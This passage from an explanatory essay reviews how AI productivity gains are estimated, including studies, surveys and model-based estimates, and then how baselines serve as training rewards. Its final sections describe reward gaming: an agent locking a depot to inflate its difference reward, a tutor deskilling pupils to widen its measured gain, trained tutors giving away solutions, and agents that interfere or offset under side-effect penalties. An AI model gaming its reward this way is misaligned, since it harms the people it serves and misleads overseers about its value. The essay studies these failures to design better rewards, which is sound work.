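Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used difference-in-differences to estimate how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected the output of GitHub users, with a sample of about 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days after the ban. Their overall activity did not change significantly, nor did any measure for users who listed no organization.

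They used synthetic control, with the other EU countries in their data as donors, to find out whether Italians got around the ChatGPT ban. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were 52 points above the baseline on Google's relative scale. Use of Tor bridges, which help people get past internet blocks, was about 9% above its baseline that week. Some people in Italy therefore probably still had access to ChatGPT during the ban.

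A year later the same researchers replaced the paper with one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output, but newer users, who had joined GitHub since 2017, became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from about 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. This pattern didn't appear when the researchers repeated the analysis with false start dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one before Easter 2022.

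The second paper is better evidence because it has a larger sample and more checks, but we can learn little from it about the value of ChatGPT over months or years. It covers four days, during which Italians could still use GitHub Copilot. Experienced users may also have lost time looking for ways around the ban, which would make them seem more dependent on the tool than they were. As with the colonoscopy doctors, people who have just lost an AI tool may work differently from people who never had it.

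### Coding assistants in open-source projects and at Microsoft

Song, Agarwal and Wen used GitHub's own records of who used Copilot in 2021 and 2022 for *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024). They compared 4,491 projects that had at least one Copilot user with 3,146 that had none, and ended the study before ChatGPT became popular. Copilot use increased the number of merged pull requests by 5.9%, but pull requests took 8% longer to merge on average. The number merged within three days still rose by 4.1%.

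Song and colleagues used generalized synthetic control, which is designed to detect hidden trends that affect some projects more than others, such as a boom in one programming language. It found none. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that simpler adjustments were enough, but it also means the baseline is essentially a difference-in-differences one and depends on parallel trends. The study also counted a project as an adopter from the first month in which any contributor used Copilot. Projects that attract more contributors are more likely to include a Copilot user, so growth could have caused a project to be counted as an adopter, rather than adoption causing growth. Song and colleagues got similar results when they predicted adoption from Copilot use among contributors' past collaborators, which reduces this concern.

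*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used a related method at Microsoft. The researchers followed engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. Colleagues who never used either tool served as donors. The researchers fitted the baseline to 461 days of earlier data. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the baseline (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers used a false adoption date in October 2025, the estimate was -1.1% (-10.6% to 8.6%).

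The long history and the placebo test make this one of the stronger studies of its kind, but the 24% is probably somewhat too high. The placebo test suggests that the two groups kept pace in the autumn, but it doesn't show that they would have kept pace in January without the agents. An engineer who starts a coding-heavy project in January has reason both to try a coding agent and to merge more code. The donors also hadn't tried either tool by the end of April, and some may have moved to work that involved little coding. Everyone already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures what the new agents added to older AI.

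### Running out of donors

In the satisfaction example, suppose Donor B had quietly adopted AI in year 3 and gained 6 points from it. Without AI it would have scored 64 instead of 70. The correct baseline would be (46 + 64) / 2 = 55, and the true effect of AI on the firm would be 8 points instead of 5. In general:

estimated effect = true effect - sum of (each donor's weight × that donor's gain from AI)

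If the donors gain as much from AI as the adopter does, the estimated effect is zero however useful the AI is.

Donors without AI are getting harder to find. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that coding agents spread very quickly on GitHub, and METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4% in February 2026. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects that adopted coding agents with projects with the same earlier exposure to AI code editors. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), that study matched 401 adopters with no sign of earlier AI use to 606 comparison projects, but found only 73 comparison projects for the 117 adopters that already used AI editors.

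It is also hard to build a synthetic control for a country. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that other major countries were quickly catching up with the United States. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 European countries, reports low AI use at work in Romania, Kosovo, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but no mixture of those three would look much like France.

Much AI use is also never disclosed publicly, so a project that doesn't mention AI may still be using it. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined more than 200,000 projects and collected 1,292 open mentions of generative AI from 156 of them.

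Synthetic control has an advantage here because usually only a few donors get any weight. West Germany's baseline used five of the 16 available countries. An evaluator can contact those few donors and ask what AI they use and when they started.

Later adopters can also serve as donors until they adopt, as in a staged rollout. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) compared 5,000 developers who started using Claude Code between April and September 2025 with 5,000 who started in the following six months. The study excluded 214 who had already used a rival agent. Later adopters probably resemble early adopters more than people who never adopt do, but they can provide a baseline for only a few months.

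When everyone has access to AI, an evaluator can still compare work that AI affects a lot with work that it affects less. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses this way. The pandemic had also recently changed grades, and the data can't show whether its effects had ended or persisted. AI raised average grades by 0.010 points if they had ended, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.071 points if they had persisted.

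### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

If there are no donors, a language model can read a record of AI-assisted work and estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) did this for 100,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken a professional 1.4 hours on average, and that using Claude saved about 80% of the time.

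Anthropic checked Claude's estimates against 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between estimated and actual time was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts, so Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation in log time and the developers' for about 45%. Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. Anthropic had no recorded times for the conversations themselves, so the accuracy of the estimates for tasks such as legal advice or lesson plans is unknown.

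The estimated 80% time saving is probably too high, because the conversation doesn't show Claude what people do after it ends. An 80% saving cuts 84 minutes of work to 17. If the user then spends another 17 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 60%. Some answers are also useless. Anthropic had calculated that savings like these could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, but The Decoder reports that the company roughly halved its forecast after measuring how often Claude succeeded.

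Claude's estimates also assume that people would have done the same work without AI. In one extreme case, Claude estimated that curriculum work that took 11 minutes would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours. If the teacher would instead have spent an hour adapting last year's plan, the AI saved 49 minutes rather than over four hours. The research group Epoch AI makes the same point about its own model-based estimates for software engineers, and treats them as an upper limit on the time saved.

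METR (2026) also treats its estimates as a rough upper limit. It collected 5,305 records of seven of its staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. It estimated the time staff spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the first figure by the second, METR estimated that staff completed these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI.

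METR checked GPT-5's time estimates against 34 estimates by its own staff. They usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, and GPT-5's were mostly longer. This is a weaker test than Anthropic's, because the staff were also guessing. METR also checked eight code changes for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI, and found that it made up about 47% of the estimated time. The count of actual time could be too low or too high, since half an hour of silently reading code counts as nothing and a one-word message counts as ten minutes.

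Even an accurate figure for these tasks would overstate the effect on a whole job. If someone spends four hours working four times as fast and four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is 2.5 times as much as before.

An economic model can also produce an estimate from a historical baseline. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code grew far more than releases, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption.

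### Simulated people as a control group

An evaluator could also have a language model simulate the patients or students who go without the AI. This would be cheap, and simulated people wouldn't use AI outside the study. But their results are a useful baseline only if they do about as well, and fail about as often, as real people would.

Simulations are more reliable for testing a statistical method than for replacing people in a control group, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) used 182,565 yearly records of invented firms. The researchers had set the effect of AI themselves, so they could check whether their method recovered it.

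A model playing a struggling student may know too much, which would set the baseline too high and make the AI look less useful. Telling the model to make mistakes could set the baseline too low, and the result would depend on how many mistakes the evaluator asked for. In the Oxford study of medical advice, Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, and found these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail.

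Before relying on simulated people, an evaluator should compare them with a real control group on the same task. For example, simulated students could replace StudentBench's control group only if they improved between the two tests by about as much as the real students who watched videos.

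## Asking people what would have happened without the AI

Instead of asking a language model how long some work would have taken without AI, an evaluator can ask the person who did it. This is cheap and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But the person never saw the baseline either. Someone who says "it saved me an hour" has done a subtraction, usually without noticing:

time saved = imagined time without AI - remembered time with AI

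Either part can be wrong. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, checked them separately using small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists. One group predicted how much time and mental effort the tasks would take. People in another group were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
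| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take without the AI. They misjudged the time with it, since writing a prompt took 49 seconds on average and dealing with the answer took another 38. The chatbot saved 7.5 seconds, which could easily be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made people 10 seconds slower. The results show that a tool can make work feel easier while hardly making it faster. But these were predictions about tasks of a few minutes, so they don't show how well people remember a week of real work.

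### What distorts the answer

When asked about time, people may therefore answer about effort. Some developers in METR's early-2025 trial said that working with AI was less tiring, and Becker and colleagues list a trade of speed for ease as a possible but unproven reason for the slowdown. Less tiring work is a real benefit, but an evaluator should ask about it separately.

Successes are also easier to remember than small losses. Suppose AI saves someone an hour on one task and adds five minutes to each of 19 others. They have lost 35 minutes overall, but they remember the saved hour when they answer a survey.

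Like a language model's estimates, people's answers may include time saved on work they would never have attempted without the AI. Suppose someone spends two hours using AI to make a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. If they wouldn't have made the chart without AI, they gained a chart but spent two extra hours, rather than saving 18.

Finally, people may want to justify the tool, especially if they argued for buying it or work for the company that makes it. Knowing about this problem can also change their answers. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in its 2026 survey of technical workers. METR thinks they probably lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have lowered them too much.

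### What developers believed and what METR measured

The best-known evidence on such beliefs comes from the early-2025 trial.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% shorter |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

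The developers' final estimate was 39 percentage points away from the measured effect. At the measured effect, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A developer who remembered the 119 minutes correctly and believed that AI had cut the time by 20% was imagining a baseline of 119 / 0.80, or about 149 minutes.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the trial was small. But even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, a 2% slowdown, the developers were off by 22 percentage points.

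The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for those done without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is very hard to see from one's own experience. Each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. If the standard deviation of task times is about equal to their average, the difference between the averages of two sets of eight tasks has a standard deviation of about 50% of the average task time from chance alone, which is too much variation for anyone to notice a 19% slowdown.

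Philipp Burckhardt, one of the participants, wrote in a blog post that he would still like to believe the AI did no harm, but he accepted that it may have helped less than expected or even got in the way (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*).

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, by writing down how long they had spent on each task. But they didn't have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, because the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it were the baseline.

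### Speed and value

A question about productivity can have several correct answers, even for someone with a perfect memory. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, so the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each.

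| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could you do your old work? | 8 / (4 + 0.8) | 1.67 times |
| How much more valuable is your output? | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| How much longer would your present work take without AI? | (4 + 20) / 8 | 3 times |

The middle row assumes the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The last question gives the highest answer because it assumes the engineer would still write four pull requests a day at five hours each, when they would actually write fewer.

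The difference can be much larger. If someone spends a tenth of their week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of their work, the whole week's work appears to go 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), though the website may be worth very little. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

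This order, with value in the middle, depends on people knowing where AI helps and dividing their time accordingly. The early-2025 trial is a reason to doubt that they always do.

METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three versions of the value question was used. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

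The lower figures come from a better question, but they may still be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of people invited by email took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been the most likely to reply.

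Respondents estimated their own gain in March 2025 at a median of 1.3 times. This is close to the estimate from developers in the early-2025 trial, who believed AI cut their time by 20%, making them 1.25 times as fast. The agreement suggests that people can answer METR's question consistently, but the developers in the trial were wrong.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it, compared with 28% and 20% a year earlier. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. If both shares measure work in the same way, about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27) would not have been done without Claude. This was worth asking about, because readers can't interpret the 50% properly without knowing how much of the extra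 output people would have missed.

The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that both facts may have inflated the results, and that people may misremember how they worked a year ago. As partial support, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer after the company adopted its coding agent, but that is a before-and-after comparison, with the weaknesses described earlier.

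Anthropic also suggests that its staff may have learned which tasks to give to AI, and that METR's trial didn't account for this skill. This is only partly convincing, because developers in the trial could also choose not to use AI on any task where it was allowed, and they were still slower on average.

A later staff survey at Anthropic, which METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people, produced a fourfold gain for the model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic didn't publish the question, and lists four things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

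- AI is as useful as having everyone work that many times faster without it.
- AI is as useful as having that many times as many staff without it.
- Last week's work would have taken that many times as long without AI.
- AI did a certain share of the work.

A fourfold gain in the first sense would be extraordinary, but a few Cadillac tasks could produce one in the third sense. The essay's low-confidence estimate for the first sense is about 1.55 times. The wording matters more because Anthropic used the survey in a safety assessment.

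### "I would have missed" it

People also testify about single cases. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda Health in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold. After AI Consult displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, Njeri listened to his chest and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart condition and started treatment. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said.

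There is no good reason to doubt Njeri's account. Njeri knew what the diagnosis was going to be before the alert appeared, and most people who imagine a baseline know less than that. The account can be true even though the randomized trial of AI Consult found no clear reduction in treatment failures.

If AI Consult prevented one treatment failure in every 1,000 patients, that would be about five patients in the trial's AI group, and each could have a story like this one. But comparing the two groups' failure counts would not reveal an effect that small. The counts were 102 and 94, and chance alone gives the difference between two such counts a standard deviation of about 14.

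The trial might also have missed a rescue because it followed patients for only 14 days. A baby sent home with a cold and an undiagnosed heart condition could seem better within two weeks and become ill months later.

The AI may also harm some patients while helping others. A clinician who dealt with an alert and then forgot to ask about an allergy would probably never connect the two, so they wouldn't report the alert as a cause. Collecting more stories of rescues can't show how often this happens.

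Njeri's statement is about the diagnosis on that day, but the alert's effect on the child depends on what would have happened later without it. If another clinician had heard the whoosh a week later, the alert brought treatment forward by a week. If nobody had heard it for years, the alert may have saved his life.

A case like this is good evidence that the tool can help and of how it helps. It also suggests what to count. Penda's 2025 study saved the warnings that its control group never saw, so an evaluator could use them to find babies with a raised heart rate and count how often clinicians examined the heart without an alert. The baseline would then come from what clinicians in a comparison group did rather than from what one clinician imagined.

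### When people estimated the effect well

Self-reports are sometimes roughly accurate. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students took a second test a week after studying. At the end of the trial, they estimated how many questions they had got right on that test and how many they would have got right in the other group.

| Estimated effect of AI access on scores | Students without AI access | Students with AI access |
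|---|---|---|
| On their own score | 25.5 points higher | 3.0 points higher |
| On other students' scores | 14.2 points higher | 11.2 points higher |

The measured effect was 3.9 percentage points, so students who had only imagined using AI overestimated its effect on them more than sixfold.

The accuracy of the students who'd had access to AI is encouraging, but the measured effect was uncertain. Its p-value of 0.068 implies a 95% interval from about zero to 8 points, so many modest guesses would look accurate. The same students thought AI had helped others almost four times as much as it had helped them. An accurate average also doesn't mean each student was accurate, because high and low guesses can cancel out.

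Using AI had the opposite effect in another experiment by Yu and colleagues. They randomly assigned people to do two tasks with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use the chatbot for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to think that working alone would be faster.

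Feedback may explain this. The students had just taken two tests without AI, so they had some idea of how much they had learned. The people doing small tasks had no such feedback on how long the work would have taken without AI. But METR's developers worked both with and without AI for months and still misjudged the difference in time, so experience doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. An evaluator should treat estimates from people who have never used a tool as guesses, and test estimates from people who have.

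### How to ask

The wording of a question can strongly influence the answers. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked people how long a task that traditionally takes a day would take with AI, and about 95% gave an answer that implied that AI would save time. Respondents had to imagine the task as well as the baseline, and they could easily pick a task that suits AI.

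People can report much smaller time savings when asked about their actual work. Among workers who had used generative AI in the week before a survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that working time fell by an average of 3.8%. About half reported a change close to zero, and a few reported that AI had made their work take longer. The two results are compatible, because halving the time for a task that fills 8% of the week saves only 4% of the week. The second result is much closer to what an employer needs to know.

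An evaluator can improve self-reports in several ways:

- **Ask about particular recent tasks.** Choose three at random from the person's calendar or work records, so that they can't pick the successes. For each, ask what they would have done without AI, with "nothing" and "a simpler version" among the choices.
- **Get estimates before assignment.** METR's developers made their forecasts this way, so the assignment couldn't influence them. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but the forecasts showed that these tasks had been slightly harder to begin with. Adjusting for this brought the slowdown down to 19%. The forecasts were useful even though the developers were wrong about AI.
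- **Use a time diary.** People should note when they start and stop, including time spent writing prompts and checking answers. Those who do other work while an agent runs should record their own active time and the total wait separately. METR thinks that careful questions combined with time-use studies could be informative despite the problems with self-report.
- **Make honesty easy.** Collect answers anonymously, keep the survey short, and publish the exact question with the result.

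METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be more detached than the person using the tool. But they still have to imagine the baseline, and a manager who chose the tool has a reason to defend it.

Checking whether answers are consistent catches careless respondents but not mistakes that respondents share. Another check is to ask what people would give up to keep the tool. The median respondent to METR's survey said 29% of a month's salary, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer seriously.

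### Correcting the answers with a randomized subsample

The best remedy is to run a trial with a small random sample of the people surveyed and use it to correct everyone's answers. Suppose 1,000 employees report that AI cuts the time their tasks take by an average of 40%. The company picks 100 of them at random and, for a month, lets chance decide which of their tasks they do with AI. These 100 had also reported a 40% saving, but the trial finds a saving of 15%. They overstated it by 25 points, so:

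corrected saving = everyone's report - (subsample's report - subsample's measured saving)

= 40 - (40 - 15) = 15%

The uncertainty in the subsample carries over to the corrected figure. If the 25-point overstatement has a margin of error of 10 points, the saving could be from about 5% to 25%. Surveying another 10,000 people wouldn't narrow that range, but including more people in the trial would.

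The survey is useful when the subsample happens to differ from everyone else. Here it doesn't, so the corrected figure is the same as the trial's result. If the 100 had reported 44% and the trial had measured 17%, their overstatement would have been 27 points and the corrected figure for the company 13%. The survey would have shown that the subsample was a little keener on AI than the rest of the staff.

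The company might also want to correct the answers of particular departments. It then has to decide whether people overstate by a fixed amount or in proportion to what they report:

| Department's reported saving | Subtract 25 points | Multiply by 15/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% *longer* | 7.5% |

The two methods agree only at 40%. With a large enough subsample, the company can find out which fits better by comparing the measured savings of people who reported high figures with those of people who reported low ones. Until then, it should apply the correction only to the overall average.

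The company should survey everyone before choosing the subsample, since people who know their answers are about to be checked may answer more carefully. The correction also fails if many people in the subsample refuse to work without AI, or leave out the tasks on which AI helps most. The company needs to repeat the correction when the tools change.

A company can't use the 39-point gap from METR's trial as a substitute for running its own. That figure comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well. METR notes that surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are also more recent and so cover better AI. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

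## Using a baseline to reward an AI system in training

A company usually estimates how much an AI system helps in order to make a decision, such as whether to keep paying for it. A developer can also use the estimate as a *reward*, a score that training pushes an AI system to raise. A mistake in the baseline then does more damage, because training favors any behavior that exploits the mistake.

Researchers who train AI systems also use "baseline" to mean a number they subtract from the reward to make learning less erratic.

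### Subtracting a number to reduce noise

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the system picks action *a* with probability π(a), which depends on an adjustable setting θ. A *policy-gradient* method changes θ in proportion to the average of R × d log π(a)/dθ, where R is the reward. Subtracting a baseline *b* from R lowers that average by b × E[d log π(a)/dθ], which is zero:

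E[d log π(a)/dθ] = Σ π(a) × (1/π(a)) × dπ(a)/dθ = Σ dπ(a)/dθ

= d(Σ π(a))/dθ = d(1)/dθ = 0

The last step works because the probabilities always add up to 1. The proof also requires *b* to be the same whichever action the system takes, though *b* can differ from one situation to another. A common choice for *b* is the system's expected reward in its current situation.

Suppose a system chooses between two answers with equal probability. Answer A earns 101 and answer B earns 99. If θ is the log-odds of choosing A, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and -0.5 for B. Without a baseline, the update is +50.5 when the system tries A and -49.5 when it tries B, so each update strongly favours whichever answer the system tried, even though the average update is only 0.5. With a baseline of 100, the update is 0.5 in both cases. Training has the same goal but needs far fewer attempts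 to find the better answer.

### Crediting one member of a team

When several AI agents share a reward, most of what each agent receives depends on what the others did. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer dealt with this by paying each agent a *difference reward*:

difference reward = team's reward - team's reward if this agent had taken a default action

Suppose three robots deliver 30 parcels in a day, and would have delivered 24 if robot A had stayed at the depot. A's difference reward is 30 minus 24, or 6. The 24 doesn't depend on what A does that day, so anything A does to raise its reward also raises the team's total.

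*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this in a simulation where agents chose which of seven nights to go to a bar. Splitting each night's value equally among the agents who came led to poor results that got worse over time. Rewarding every agent with the week's total value eventually led to the best possible result, and the difference reward reached it much faster. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that the subtraction in the difference reward removes some of the noise from other agents' activity.

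The default action can be hard to choose. If robot A's default were its usual route, on which the team would have delivered 29 parcels, its reward would be 1 instead of 6. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) avoid choosing a default. Their method, COMA, estimates the team's long-run reward for each action an agent could have taken, with its teammates' actions unchanged. The baseline is the average of these estimates, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action. Foerster and colleagues show that this baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so it reduces noise without changing the goal. In simulated StarCraft battles, COMA significantly outperformed similar methods that lacked this baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that a baseline that removes the agent altogether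 also leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's current actions.

A difference reward can change the goal when an agent's earlier actions affect its later baselines. Suppose a team delivers 30 parcels a day and would deliver 24 without robot A, so A's reward is 6. On Monday, A locks the depot so that only A can open it. On Tuesday, the team delivers 20 parcels but would have delivered none without A. A's reward for Tuesday is therefore 20, even though the team delivered 10 fewer parcels than before.

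COMA avoids this because it scores Monday's action by its effect on all of the team's later deliveries. Wolpert and Tumer's fuller definition also avoids it, because its baseline resets everything the agent's action affected. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) loosely compares the result to a world in which the agent "had never existed".

### How a tutor can lower its own baseline

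An AI tutor can make itself indispensable in a similar way. Suppose a pupil scores 60 on a test before getting one of two tutors:

| | Score with the tutor's help | Score without help | Gain over unaided score now | Gain over score before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Tutor B | 78 | 45 | 33 | 18 |

Measured against what the pupil can now do alone, tutor B earns more than three times as much as tutor A, even though the pupil does worse with it both aided and unaided. The reason becomes clear when we split the reward into two parts:

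aided now - unaided now = (aided now - before) + (before - unaided now)

- Tutor A: 10 = 20 - 10
- Tutor B: 33 = 18 + 15

The second part rewards a tutor for every point of ability the pupil loses and penalizes it for every point the pupil gains. If doing pupils' work for them widens the gap between their aided and unaided scores, training will make the tutor do more of it, even if nobody intends that. The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason to take the possibility of such skill loss seriously.

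Using the score before deployment as the baseline removes this incentive, because the tutor can't change that score. But it is a poor estimate of what the pupil would have scored without the tutor. If ordinary lessons would have raised the pupil's score to 66, both tutors get credit for six points they didn't cause. This doesn't change which tutor the training favors, but it would exaggerate a public claim about how much either tutor helped.

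The developer also has to choose the right outcome to measure. A third tutor that raised the aided score to 85 and left the unaided score at 45 would earn 25 against the original score, more than tutor A. If the goal is learning, the developer should reward the change in the *unaided* score, which is 10 for tutor A and -15 for the other two.

### Training tutors on what students learn

Recent attempts to train AI tutors to improve student learning have moved towards this kind of reward, mostly with simulated students. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) favored tutor messages that a model predicted would lead the student to answer correctly in the next turn, and that GPT-4o judged to be good teaching. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewarded a tutor when a simulated student could solve the problem after their conversation.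 The tutor could raise that reward most easily by revealing the solution, so the researchers balanced the reward against a penalty for doing so.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. Their student is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that doesn't change during training. It attempts a problem before the conversation begins, so the tutor "cannot lower its own baseline". After discussing a similar problem with the tutor, it attempts the first one again and can see only what it wrote itself during the conversation. If the share of correct attempts rises, the learning gain is:

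learning gain = (after - before) / (1 - before)

If the share falls, the gain is the share after minus the share before. On the unaided scores in the example, tutor A gets (0.70 - 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.25 and tutor B gets 0.45 - 0.60 = -0.15.

Even this reward didn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues added two rules, under which a tutor forfeits its reward if it says something false or gives away the solution. When they removed the rules for their smallest tutor, the share of conversations in which it gave away the solution rose from 31% to 61%. The measured learning gain barely changed (0.25 with the rules and 0.23 without), because the simulated student did about as well after copying a solution as after working one out. The reward alone therefore didn't discourage the tutor from giving away solutions. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages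 are uncertain.

Training also made the largest tutor stop a useful practice, asking students to work independently, probably because each training conversation covered only one problem and independent work takes longer to help. A reward based on a test weeks later could capture that benefit, if the simulated student could remember what it learned for that long.

*StudentSim* (2026) bases its simulated students on the behavior of real learners. In a chess experiment, experts rated a tutor trained with these students as more accurate and personalized than one trained with a language model that had only been told to act like a student. But expert ratings don't measure what anyone learned. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence about human learning gains from such tutors, and even less about whether the gains last or carry over to new problems.

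None of these tutors learned from rewards based on real pupils' later test results. One obstacle is the number of pupils required. If about half of pupils pass a test, a trial comparing two tutors needs nearly 10,000 pupils per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. A simulated student, by contrast, can take the same test 16 times after every conversation, as Llama did. A company with millions of users could run trials large enough with real people, but it would have to persuade them to take a test without the AI.

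### Three baselines for penalizing side effects

Developers can also use a baseline to discourage an agent from causing damage while it does a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward - β × (deviation of the current state from the baseline state)

The number β sets the size of the penalty. One of their measures of deviation counts how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach, so breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

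The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. If the person ate the sushi, the world would differ from its starting state, so the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of deviation. Krakovna and her co-authors call this *interference*.

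The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. In one test, a belt carries sushi to a person, who would have eaten it anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. But the vase is broken in the baseline world, so the agent may keep being penalized for as long as the real one is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

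The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid. This baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in the tests, but it can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state.

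The designer still has to define "doing nothing". If a driving agent does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill anyway, so a penalty measured against that baseline wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling the coffee. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would have to find an equivalent for every task.

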